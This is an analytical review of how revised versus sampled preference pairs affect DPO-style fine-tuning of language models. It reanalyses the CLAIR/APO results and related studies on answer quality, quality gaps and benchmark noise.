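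None of these three groups trained on revised pairs. The direct evidence that APO-zero suits minimal edits comes from an experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, in which CLAIR pairs worked best with APO-zero and much worse with DPO.

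## Revised pairs against sampled pairs in one experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five objectives on each of four datasets: the CLAIR pairs, the on-policy judge pairs, the off-policy judge pairs and the Stronger Preferred pairs. GPT-4-turbo revised the answers for the CLAIR pairs, judged the on-policy pairs and wrote the independent answers for the Stronger Preferred pairs, so the strength of the helper model is the same in these three datasets. The off-policy judge pairs came ready-made from UltraFeedback.

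The objectives were DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, paired KTO, and SFT on the winning answers alone. Each run lasted 18 epochs (passes over the data) with the same learning rate, and $\beta$ was 0.1 for every objective except SFT, which doesn't use it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each epoch.

The main test for the checkpoints was MixEval-Hard, which draws its questions from 16 older benchmarks. GPT-3.5-turbo grades each answer against a known correct one. The benchmark's ranking of models correlates at 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's, and it is cheap enough to run on every checkpoint. The experiment used two editions with different questions, from June and August 2024. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45 percent on the June edition and 40.5 percent on the August edition.

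The tables show the change from those scores in percentage points. Each cell gives the best of the 18 checkpoints, followed by the average of all 18.

| June edition | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 / −1.68 | 4.00 / 0.56 | 1.10 / −0.74 | −5.00 / −6.94 |
| Paired KTO | 2.15 / 0.79 | 2.45 / −0.51 | −1.00 / −2.89 | −1.20 / −5.21 |
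| SFT | 0.95 / −1.63 | 0.65 / −0.91 | −1.95 / −1.63 | 2.45 / 0.49 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 / 2.93 | 4.65 / 0.02 | 0.80 / −1.99 | −1.70 / −2.72 |
| APO-down | −1.05 / −5.22 | 3.65 / 1.60 | 2.70 / 0.64 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

| August edition | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.05 / 2.77 | 5.20 / 2.71 | 4.30 / 2.85 | −3.10 / −4.40 |
| Paired KTO | 4.65 / 2.92 | 5.05 / 1.13 | 4.05 / 1.18 | 2.25 / 0.50 |
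| SFT | 2.70 / 0.92 | 4.20 / 2.55 | 2.85 / 0.42 | 5.05 / 2.73 |
| APO-zero | 5.95 / 4.39 | 5.35 / 2.19 | 4.65 / 1.26 | −4.85 / −12.02 |
| APO-down | −1.20 / −3.61 | 4.25 / 3.06 | 4.80 / 3.52 | 1.65 / 0.16 |

One of the June figures for SFT on the off-policy judge pairs must be wrong, because the best checkpoint (−1.95) is worse than the average one (−1.63). The September 2024 preprint by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also mistakenly gave CLAIR the same June SFT figures as the on-policy judge pairs, which the published version corrects. Both errors concern SFT, so they don't affect the main comparison.

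### The case for revision

CLAIR pairs with APO-zero gave the largest gain in the experiment. On the June edition, the best checkpoint gained 7.65 points, closing 45 percent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, and the average checkpoint gained 2.93. With the same objective, the on-policy judge pairs gained 4.65 at the best checkpoint and 0.02 on average. CLAIR with APO-zero also had the highest best-checkpoint and average scores on the August edition.

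With Stronger Preferred pairs, even the best of the 18 checkpoints scored lower on the June edition than the untrained model for every objective except SFT. SFT on the winning answers gained 2.45 points on the June edition and 5.05 on the August one, so the losses came from training on the difference between those answers and the target model's. CLAIR's pairs draw on the same two models, yet with APO-zero its best checkpoint was 9.35 points ahead of the best Stronger Preferred one, a gap too large to be due to chance.

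D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the contrast created by revision is "a major driver of performance". The control partly supports this, because it shows that a strong answer written independently works poorly when paired with the target model's own answer in contrastive training. It is weaker evidence on the choice that most builders face, between revised pairs and two ranked samples from the target model, because the two samples were almost as similar to each other as the answers in a CLAIR pair. CLAIR's lead over the sampled pairs could also come from better winning answers, as the analysis in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* would suggest.

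### The gain depends on the objective

DPO is the most widely used of the five objectives, and under it revised pairs did not outperform sampled pairs. On the June edition, CLAIR gained 0.55 points at best and lost 1.68 on average, while the on-policy judge pairs gained 4.00 at best and 0.56 on average. On the August edition the two were practically tied, with best gains of 5.05 for CLAIR and 5.20 for the judge pairs, and average gains of 2.77 and 2.71. The evidence that CLAIR is worse than sampled pairs under DPO comes from one edition and is no firmer than the evidence for its lead under APO-zero.

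CLAIR's results also vary much more between objectives. Its June averages span about 8 points (−5.22 to 2.93), compared with 2.5 for the on-policy judge pairs (−0.91 to 1.60). The ranges on the August edition are similar in size. Averaged over all five objectives, CLAIR changed the score by −0.96 points on the June edition and 1.48 on the August one, compared with 0.15 and 2.33 for the on-policy judge pairs. A builder who can't choose the objective carefully would have done better with sampled pairs.

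D'Oosterlinck and colleagues judge each dataset by its result with its best objective. This is reasonable, since nobody would choose APO-down for pairs with superior winning answers. For the on-policy judge pairs, however, the best objective depends on the measure. APO-zero gave the best single checkpoint on both editions, but APO-down gave the best average. When each dataset is judged by its best average, CLAIR leads by 1.33 points on the June edition (2.93 against 1.60) and, by coincidence, by the same amount on the August edition (4.39 against 3.06). This lead is smaller than the headline result suggests, but more consistent.

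The lead at the best checkpoint shrinks from 3.00 points on the June edition to 0.60 on the August edition. The June edition has 988 questions, and if the August edition has about as many, 0.60 points is about six questions.

### Sampled pairs win on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses a language model to pick the better of two answers, one from the model being tested and one from a baseline. The length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Because AlpacaEval is expensive to run, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested only the two checkpoints from each run that had done best on MixEval-Hard, and averaged the results.

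| Data and objective | Change in win rate (points) | Change in answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR, DPO | 2.65 | +966 |
| CLAIR, APO-zero | 5.08 | +520 |
| On-policy judge, DPO | 4.98 | +341 |
| On-policy judge, APO-zero | 5.51 | +484 |
| On-policy judge, APO-down | 7.63 | +386 |
| Stronger Preferred, SFT | 6.99 | +1,883 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give two reasons to trust this test less. Its judge has no correct answers to check against, and the length adjustment works only if a model writes some long answers and some short ones. If every answer is longer than the baseline's, there is no evidence of how good the model's shorter answers would be. The researchers suspect this inflated the 6.99 for SFT on the Stronger Preferred pairs.

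That objection doesn't explain the lead of the on-policy judge pairs, because the models trained on them lengthened their answers less than the CLAIR models did under the same objective in both comparisons above. If anything, a GPT-4 judge might favour a model trained on GPT-4-turbo's wording, which would help CLAIR. The lead of 2.55 points is modest, though, given that the win rates Yao and colleagues measured on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

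### Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints

The 7.65 is the highest of 18 scores on the benchmark used to select it. Even if the scores only varied independently around a constant average, the best of 18 would usually beat that average by about 1.8 standard deviations. For CLAIR with APO-zero, the standard deviation between checkpoints is 1.98 points, so picking the best one would add about 3.6 points. The best checkpoint actually beat the average by 4.72 points.

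Some of that scatter reflects real changes in the model, which can improve for several epochs and then get worse. A well-chosen checkpoint should therefore beat the average, which includes checkpoints that nobody would use. But the checkpoint has to be chosen without looking at the test questions. With two editions of MixEval-Hard, one could choose it using the June questions and report its score on the August ones. The published tables instead give each edition's maximum separately, and the two may come from different epochs.

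Reporting the best checkpoint inflates the claim that CLAIR closed 45 percent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo more than it distorts the comparison between datasets, because it also raises the score for the on-policy judge pairs. With APO-zero, the best checkpoint trained on the judge pairs beats the average one by 4.63 points, nearly the same margin as for CLAIR. Using the average checkpoint, CLAIR closed about 17 percent of that gap.

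D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report one training run for each combination of data and objective. Their standard deviations measure the spread between checkpoints of a single run, so they don't show how much the results would vary across random seeds. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* averages runs with three different seeds for most of its results, which is better practice.

### Splitting the pairs into single answers

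In an extra test in the paper's appendix, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split each pair into two single answers and trained on them with the original KTO and the unpaired form of APO-zero. The test gives some indication of how much the results can vary. The table cells again give the best and average gains.

| Objective | CLAIR, June | On-policy judge, June | CLAIR, August | On-policy judge, August |
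|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 3.75 / 1.47 | 3.50 / 1.28 | 5.80 / 4.12 | 4.85 / 2.70 |
| APO-zero, unpaired | 1.40 / −1.49 | 4.35 / 1.31 | 3.20 / 1.13 | 5.60 / 3.92 |

Unpaired APO-zero has the same terms as the paired version, but switching to it reduced CLAIR's average gain from 2.93 to −1.49 on the June edition and from 4.39 to 1.13 on the August one. The gain from on-policy judge pairs rose from 0.02 to 1.31 on the June edition and from 2.19 to 3.92 on the August one.

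One explanation favours revision. Splitting a pair stops the push on its shared text from cancelling exactly, which would affect revised pairs more because they share more text. But KTO also trained on single answers, and it did well with CLAIR on both editions. The split may also have changed the number of training steps, since a batch of 16 single answers contains half as much text as a batch of 16 pairs. Or the results may vary by several points from run to run, in which case most of the differences between CLAIR and the on-policy judge pairs would be within the noise. Repeating the runs would show how much the results vary.

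### How large is the sampling error?

A lead of 3.00 points on 988 questions is about 30 more correct answers. If each model had answered its own random set of 988 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.25. The lead would then be 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction nearly one time in five.

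The two models answered the same questions, though, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. If $d$ is the share of such questions, $\delta$ is the lead and $n$ is the number of questions, the standard error of the lead is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the lead on the June edition is 1.4 points if $d$ is 20 percent and 1.7 points if $d$ is 30 percent, so the lead is 2.1 or 1.7 standard errors. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues don't report $d$, so this lead is borderline at best, even without accounting for checkpoint selection or variation between runs. The lead of 0.60 points on the August edition is well within sampling error.

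By the same formula, with $d$ at 25 percent, a test needs about 2,200 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Detecting a true lead of 1.33 points, the lead in the best averages, would take about 11,000 questions.

### Where the points came from

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also break down the June scores by source benchmark, using the best checkpoint for each dataset. The largest sources are TriviaQA (factual trivia), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and DROP (questions about a passage, often requiring counting or arithmetic). The last two columns show each difference multiplied by the benchmark's share of the 988 questions.

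| Source | Questions | Untrained | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Part of CLAIR's gain | Part of CLAIR's lead over the judge pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 267 | 34.3 | 49.2 | 42.4 | +4.0 | +1.8 |
| MMLU | 231 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 42.0 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| DROP | 167 | 50.2 | 58.7 | 64.3 | +1.4 | −0.9 |
| The other 13 | 323 | 41.2 | 50.7 | 42.3 | +3.1 | +2.7 |

The parts add up to about 7.5 points of gain and 2.9 points of lead, slightly less than the reported 7.65 and 3.00.

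More than half of CLAIR's gain comes from TriviaQA. The model answered about 40 more of those questions correctly after training, and it is unlikely to have learned the missing facts from 29,000 corrected answers to unrelated prompts. More plausibly, it became more willing to commit to an answer, or worded its answers in a way that GPT-3.5-turbo accepted more often. The other three datasets also raised the TriviaQA score, though by less, which suggests that part of the effect is unrelated to revision. Nobody has checked these answers by hand, so the explanation remains a guess.

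Although CLAIR produced the largest gain in the headline result, its model answered about 11 fewer of the 231 MMLU questions correctly than the untrained model, a drop that could be chance. However, the best models from all four datasets did worse on MMLU than the untrained one, and the two trained on off-policy judge and Stronger Preferred pairs did worse than CLAIR's. Some loss of exam knowledge therefore seems to come with this kind of training, whatever the source of the pairs.

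By contrast, most of CLAIR's lead over the on-policy judge pairs comes from the small benchmarks, and CLAIR is behind on both MMLU and DROP. Three benchmarks with only 61, 50 and 37 questions together contribute 1.8 points. They are HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday reasoning, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions. On HellaSwag and BoolQ, the model trained on the on-policy judge pairs scored below the untrained model, so part of CLAIR's lead there comes from that drop.

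Mathematics may be a weak area for CLAIR. On the 22 questions from GSM8k, a set of school word problems, CLAIR's model scored 80.0 percent, and the model trained by SFT on complete GPT-4-turbo answers scored 84.1 percent. On the 16 harder questions from MATH, they scored 63.7 and 73.1 percent, respectively. With so few questions, these differences justify at most a follow-up experiment.

### Other comparisons

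No independent group appears to have repeated the four-dataset comparison. Yu and colleagues compared human corrections with rankings, but the rankings came from another project. Two other studies come closer, although neither isolates the effect of minimal revision.

In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) start with an ordinary preference pair and have GPT-4 edit the losing answer only where it falls short, using the winning answer as a reference. The edited answer then replaces the original winner. For question answering and mathematics, the original winner was the dataset's reference answer and the loser was the target model's own output, so the original pairs were similar to Stronger Preferred pairs and the new ones are revised pairs. For general instructions, both original answers came from other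 models, so the edited answer wasn't based on the target model's text.

They report that their method beat DPO on all three kinds of task. But the full method changes the loss as well as the data, because Jiang and colleagues found plain DPO insufficient for pairs with such small differences. Each token that differs between the two answers gets the weight

$$1 + \min\!\Big(\frac{1}{p},\, \delta\Big),$$

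where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that token and $\delta$ is now a cap on the extra weight. All other tokens keep a weight of 1. If the cap allows it, an edited word with a probability of one half counts three times as much as a word that both answers share, and less probable words count more, up to the cap. The comparison of the full method with DPO on the original pairs therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the revisions.

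Their finding about plain DPO fits CLAIR's poor result with DPO on the June edition, but not its result on the August one. They also tried the reverse, making the winning answer worse to produce a new losing answer. This performed notably worse, which they attributed to the editing model's difficulty with the task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a less powerful reviser, gave results comparable to GPT-4's.

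The second comparison holds the loss fixed. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, train models on mathematics problems with DPO in repeated rounds. The usual way to get pairs is to sample many solutions to each problem, often 8 or 16, and pair one that reaches the right answer with one that doesn't. Their method, PACE, works as follows:

1. Sample two solutions to the problem. If both are right, skip the problem.
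2. If one is right and the other wrong, use them as an ordinary sampled pair.
3. If both are wrong, show the model one of its failed solutions together with the true answer, and have it find where the reasoning went astray and write a corrected solution.
4. Remove the final answer from the correction and have the model finish from the reasoning alone. If it doesn't reach the true answer, discard the correction. This is meant to catch reasoning that merely leads up to an answer the model was given.
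5. Pair the correction, as the winner, with the failed solution.

The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with standard deviations. Time is relative.

| Source of pairs | Pairs | Time per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 17.9 |
| 2 samples | 5,246 | 0.8 | 21.7 ± 0.5 |
| 4 samples | 9,692 | 1.6 | 21.1 ± 0.8 |
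| 8 samples | 13,224 | 2.4 | 20.6 ± 0.5 |
| 16 samples | 16,241 | 4.0 | 20.7 ± 0.3 |
| PACE | 6,197 | 0.8 | 22.2 ± 0.5 |

PACE scored 1.5 points higher than 16 samples in a fifth of the time, but two samples without any correction also scored a full point higher than 16. PACE takes the same two samples before it corrects anything, so the fair test of the corrections is to compare PACE with two samples alone. PACE leads by 0.5 points in that comparison, about one standard deviation. The lead comes entirely from AMC23, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 18.0 to 20.6. On the other four benchmarks taken together, PACE did very slightly worse.

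The effect may be small because few of the pairs came from corrections. PACE produced about 950 more pairs than two samples alone, so corrections probably made up only about 15 percent of its data. The corrected solutions also may not be minimal edits. The model is instructed to find the error, and Rao and colleagues say that the two solutions potentially share their first steps, but step 4 checks only that the reasoning leads to the right answer.

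Their explanation for the decline with more samples is still a reason to consider revision in mathematics. A program accepts a sampled solution if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is faulty. When people re-examined accepted solutions, they found 28 percent wrong for problems where two attempts had produced one accepted and one rejected solution, and 49 percent wrong for problems that had needed five to eight attempts. So a builder who samples many times to get an accepted solution to a hard problem often gets a lucky guess. The check in step 4 is meant to remove such guesses from the corrections, but Rao and colleagues' human evaluation covered sampled solutions, so the error rate among the corrections is still unknown.

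## Better answers or cleaner contrast: what produces the gain

Correcting a model's answer gives a winning answer better than the original, creates a quality gap between the two, and leaves fewer spurious differences than two separately written answers would have. Any of these effects could produce the gain, and the four-dataset experiment can't separate them. But quality and the quality gap can't be the whole explanation, because the Stronger Preferred pairs had good winning answers and large gaps, and training on them mostly made the model worse.

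The mathematics of DPO seems to favour the last two explanations. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works out the training step for a log-linear policy, the simplified model that Moya and colleagues used to analyse spurious features. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two answers' features, $v$ the weights learned so far and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step on the pair changes the weights by

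$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta v^{\top}\delta)\,\delta.$$

The step points along $\delta$, and at the start of training every pair has the same factor of one half. The quality of the winning answer affects the step only through the difference between the two answers. Two mediocre answers therefore produce the same step as two excellent ones if they differ in the same way. Several experiments nevertheless find that the quality of the winning answer matters a great deal.

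### The case for better winning answers

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes the strongest claim for answer quality. Its theory starts from the premise that if a good answer never appears in the data, DPO has no signal to raise its probability. This can hold only for an idealised model in which training on one answer doesn't change the probability of any other. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" became more likely, even though it was in neither answer.

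The next result is more useful. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions that the winning and losing answers come from. If the two answers are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the losing answers come from the starting model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$. The trained model then reproduces the winning answers but does not improve on them, which is why the paper treats their quality as a limit.

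But under the same formula, a model can become better than its winning answers. Suppose the model gives a good answer 60 percent of the time, and the pairs come from two weaker sources, where 50 percent of the winning answers and 30 percent of the losing ones are good. At $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a model whose answers are good 78 percent of the time. At the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the figure is more than 99.9 percent, because the ratio is raised to the tenth power. No real training run gets that far, but the formula doesn't imply that the quality of the winning answers is a ceiling.

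It also fits revised pairs badly. A revision is made from the rejected answer, so the two aren't independent, and in a sound dataset the corrected version is always preferred to the faulty one. The loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows, so the result depends on when training stops. Ordinary datasets with one pair per prompt have the same problem.

The third result covers the case where the winning answers stay fixed and the model being trained generates fresh losing answers. For small $\beta$, the DPO gradient is approximately $\beta/2$ times the gradient of the SFT loss on the winning answers, plus a small term that penalizes moving away from the starting model. The losing answers drop out because a model's probabilities add up to one, so the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the model's own samples, is zero.

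This reasoning also applies to revised pairs at the first DPO step, because their losing answers are samples from the target model and all pairs have equal weight. On average, that step points in the same direction as SFT on the revisions, and the losing answers only reduce noise by cancelling the gradient from text the two versions share. The equivalence weakens in later steps, as the weights begin to differ between pairs and the losing answers are no longer samples from the current model.

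In the paper's test, DPO with fresh losing answers scored 37.6 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and SFT on the same winning answers scored 35.8. The two methods scored within about a point of each other on four other benchmarks.

### How much quality and gap each contributed

The other experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* start from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained with SFT but not yet on preference data. A reward model sorted the available answers to each prompt into five quality tiers.

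On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst answers always rejected, improving the preferred answers from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best answers always preferred, lowering the rejected answers from the second-best tier to the worst raised it only from 33.6 to 36.5. The first comparison doesn't isolate answer quality, because better preferred answers also widen the gap between the two answers. Bad rejected answers were still useful, since pairing the best answers with the worst gave the highest score on four of the five benchmarks.

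Another experiment controls the two factors separately. The reward model's scores are negative, so scores closer to zero are better. Before training, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval.

| Pairs | Winner's average score | Average gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good winners, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| The same winners, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Poor winners, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
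| Good winners, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| The same winners, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Poor winners, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Improving the winners at a nearly constant gap raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.3 to 4.0 points for each point of reward. Widening the gap with identical winners raised it by only 0.3 to 0.9. On this evidence, a point of winner quality adds at least two and a half times as much as a point of gap.

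That is good evidence about pairs whose answers both come from other models, as these did. The better winners probably also came from newer and stronger models with different habits, so "quality" here includes whatever else the reward model scores highly. Another result in the paper is more relevant to revision. Mixing in 10 percent on-policy data raised AlpacaEval from 34.5 to 39.4 when the winners were good, and from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. The first gain is larger than any effect of the gap in the table, although TruthfulQA fell by about two points. The paper interprets this to mean that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good winners but does not make up for poor ones.

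### A gap between two weak answers

Geng and colleagues argue almost the opposite. In their bold-headings experiment, the model wrote 24.6 headings per answer after SFT on answers with nine headings, and 81.1 after DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two. Training on the difference between two weak examples increased the number of headings more than imitating a much stronger example did.

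Headings are easy to count and exaggerate, so the more important test used ordinary answers. Developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, had built preference data for about 271,000 prompts, with large models writing the answers and GPT-4o scoring them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every winning answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every losing one, with no judging or revision.

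| Pairs used for DPO | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original recipe comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval. On the other ten benchmarks, both models average 66.1. Even a tie is surprising, because GPT-4o rated the original winning answers 4.44 out of 5 and Qwen 3B's only 3.98.

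The winners weren't weak at everything, though. Qwen 3B averages 57.5 on the benchmarks, level with the starting model, but it scores 63.1 on competition mathematics, where the starting model scores 31.2. The trained model's gain there, to 42.6, may be due as much to the quality of the winning answers as to the gap between winners and losers. The Llama pairs are clearer evidence for the effect of the gap, because Llama 3B is no better than the starting model at GSM8K's word problems (75.7 against 76.0), and training on its answers still raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

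One study tested how large the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers must be by building 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Scores improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale rated by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Gains were smaller when the preferred answers were much worse than the starting model's own, but once they were about as good, better ones added little. DPO on the 3B model's answers beat SFT on the 72B model's, though the starting model had already been trained on strong answers with SFT and may have had little left to gain from more of it.

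Two datasets made the model worse. Both paired a preferred answer from the 72B model with a rejected answer from the 32B or the 14B model, and the probabilities of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good text, since even the rejected answers were far better than anything the starting model wrote. A revised pair avoids this problem because its rejected answer is the model's own.

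Their rule of preferring the larger model's answer also worked. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5 percent of the pairs, and relabelling the data with its judgments gave 62.9 instead of 63.4. Huang and Goyal, by contrast, found that always preferring the stronger model hurt. One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B come from the same family and probably write in similar styles, which would leave fewer stray differences for DPO to learn. If so, these pairs had a fairly clean contrast as well as a gap in quality. Pairing models from different families would test this.

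### The theorem behind the gap

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between two classes. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosine between the ideal parameters and those of the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher; a cosine of 1 means a perfect classifier. Scale each model's parameters to length one, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts at right angles to the ideal, which represent each model's errors. Given enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student improves if

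$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\; e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r).$$

The left side is the useful signal, which depends on the gap between the teachers regardless of their quality. The right side measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's existing errors.

For example, cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to accuracies of about 86 percent for the student and 70 and 67 percent for the teachers. The left side is then $0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.019$. The right side is even smaller if the errors point in unrelated directions, as random directions in a high-dimensional space nearly always do.

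Here the quality gap and the spurious differences are separate terms. Choosing pairs with a larger gap raises the left side, while minimal revision is meant to shrink the right side. Under the theorem, the right side is usually negligible, so cleaner contrast would help little. I would not apply that conclusion to language models, because they learn from similar text and often share errors and habits.

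### When the gap is small

Pairs with a small gap do badly in most direct tests. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven answers per prompt: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean score $\mu$, and those nearest one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) above and below it. Each of the 21 possible pairings gave a dataset, and they ran DPO on each dataset with four models.

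Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer the answer at $\mu + 2\sigma$ over the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 48.18. With the same winner and a loser at $\mu + \sigma$, the score was 34.63, and the training loss barely fell for small gaps like this. Pairing the best answer with the worst, the widest gap, gave the lowest training loss but scored about three points below the top-scoring pairing. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower score to overfitting.

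Widening the gap with the winner held fixed gained 13.6 points here but at most 1.4 in the earlier table. The source of the losing answers may explain this apparent contradiction. In this experiment they came from the model itself, and an answer at $\mu + \sigma$ is better than about 84 percent of what the model writes. Training the model to prefer a slightly better answer still pushes it away from some of its best work. The losing answer in a revised pair is an ordinary sample, or a faulty one if the builder revises only failures, so the result probably doesn't carry over to revised pairs.

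Unreliable labels are another reason for caution. When a reward model scores two answers almost equally, its choice between them is often wrong. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026), which builds a target margin into the loss, recommends a milder margin for small-gap data if the rankings are reliable and a stronger one for large-gap data. A checked correction has a small gap and a reliable label, and studies that rank answers by score contain few such pairs.

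Pang and colleagues also got their worst DPO results from small-gap pairs, but they argue that these pairs are still useful with a different training method. Their MixDPO runs DPO on UltraFeedback's larger-gap pairs, starting with the widest gaps, and then runs SFT on the winning answers of the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than half a point. A Llama-3-8B model with basic instruction training scored 14.42 on length-controlled AlpacaEval after MixDPO, compared with 9.37 after plain DPO.

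The method is fragile. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, MixDPO scored 16.6 and plain DPO 20.4. Raising the threshold from half a point to one point, which sends more pairs to SFT, cut the AlpacaEval score to 6.48, and a threshold of 1.5 cut it to 3.80, close to the model's starting score. More important for revision, the SFT stage does not use the losing answers. These results therefore support the view that the winners in close pairs are worth imitating, but they are not evidence that a model learns from the contrast between two similar answers.

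### Pairs that branch from a shared history

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, come closer to testing contrast alone. They trained Llama models on dialogue games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain others and a second player guesses it. A program scores each game. After an SFT stage on successful games, they ran DPO on one of two datasets:

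- In whole-dialogue pairs, a successful game wins against an unsuccessful one with the same starting prompt. The two can diverge from the first move.
- In turn pairs, the two answers follow an identical history up to one move, and only the reply at that point differs.

The score is the percentage of games played within the rules multiplied by the average quality of play in those games. The table shows scores for new instances of the training games and for games the models hadn't trained on.

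| Training | 8B, training games | 8B, other games | 70B, training games | 70B, other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 40.11 | 22.53 | 53.60 | 54.40 |
| SFT, then whole-dialogue pairs | 32.33 | 19.50 | 36.92 | 45.46 |
| SFT, then turn pairs | 33.29 | 20.96 | 38.68 | 50.65 |

Turn pairs did better in all four comparisons, by between 1 and 5 points, but both kinds of DPO left the models worse than they were after SFT alone. Horst and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement caused the decline.

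The lead of turn pairs over whole-dialogue pairs isn't good evidence for clean contrast, because there were 87,626 turn pairs and only 10,123 whole-dialogue pairs. Training on turn pairs also involved a trade-off. On the training games, the 8B model kept to the rules in 71.9 percent of games after turn pairs and 63.5 percent after whole-dialogue pairs, but its quality of play was 46.3 after turn pairs and 50.9 after whole-dialogue pairs. The 70B model showed the same pattern more strongly. Some of the quality difference may arise because a model that breaks the rules in hard games is graded only on the easier ones.

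Turn pairs are not minimal edits either, because the two replies can have entirely different wording. Each pair isolates the decision at that point in the game. The labels are also rough, since Horst and colleagues assume that every move in a successful game was a good one.

### What model developers select

Some developers require both a good preferred answer and a clear gap between the two answers. For the Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), the developers sampled four answers to each prompt from the model after SFT and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and kept the pair only if the preferred answer scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. For safety prompts, scored from 1 to 5, the preferred answer needed a score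 above 3 and a lead of at least 1. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. These filters left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model.

*DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small models to read text from images, requires a minimum score gap between the two answers that depends on the better answer's score. For example, if the better answer scores between 800 and 900 points, the other must score at least 400 points less. The stated reason is that small gaps shrink the reward margin and make the updates for the two answers too similar, which impairs learning.

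Rules like these would throw away many sound revisions. If correcting a date lifts an answer from 7 to 8 out of 10, the pair fails the LLM-jp-4 test. The rules show what developers expect to work, but they are weak evidence that it does, since the finished models' scores also depend on every other step in their training.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A dataset builder could separate the three causes by using answers that contain several errors. Suppose the target model's answer, $y_0$, has three errors. A reviser corrects them one at a time in random order, changing nothing else, which gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and the error-free $y_3$. The target model then rewrites $y_3$ in its own words, keeping the facts. This adds differences in wording without making the text improbable for that model. Image descriptions would suit this method well because they often contain several errors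 that an editor can check against the picture.

| Pair (winner over loser) | Errors left in the winner | Errors corrected | Stray differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ over $y_0$ | 2 | 1 | None |
| $y_3$ over $y_2$ | 0 | 1 | None |
| $y_3$ over $y_0$ | 0 | 3 | None |
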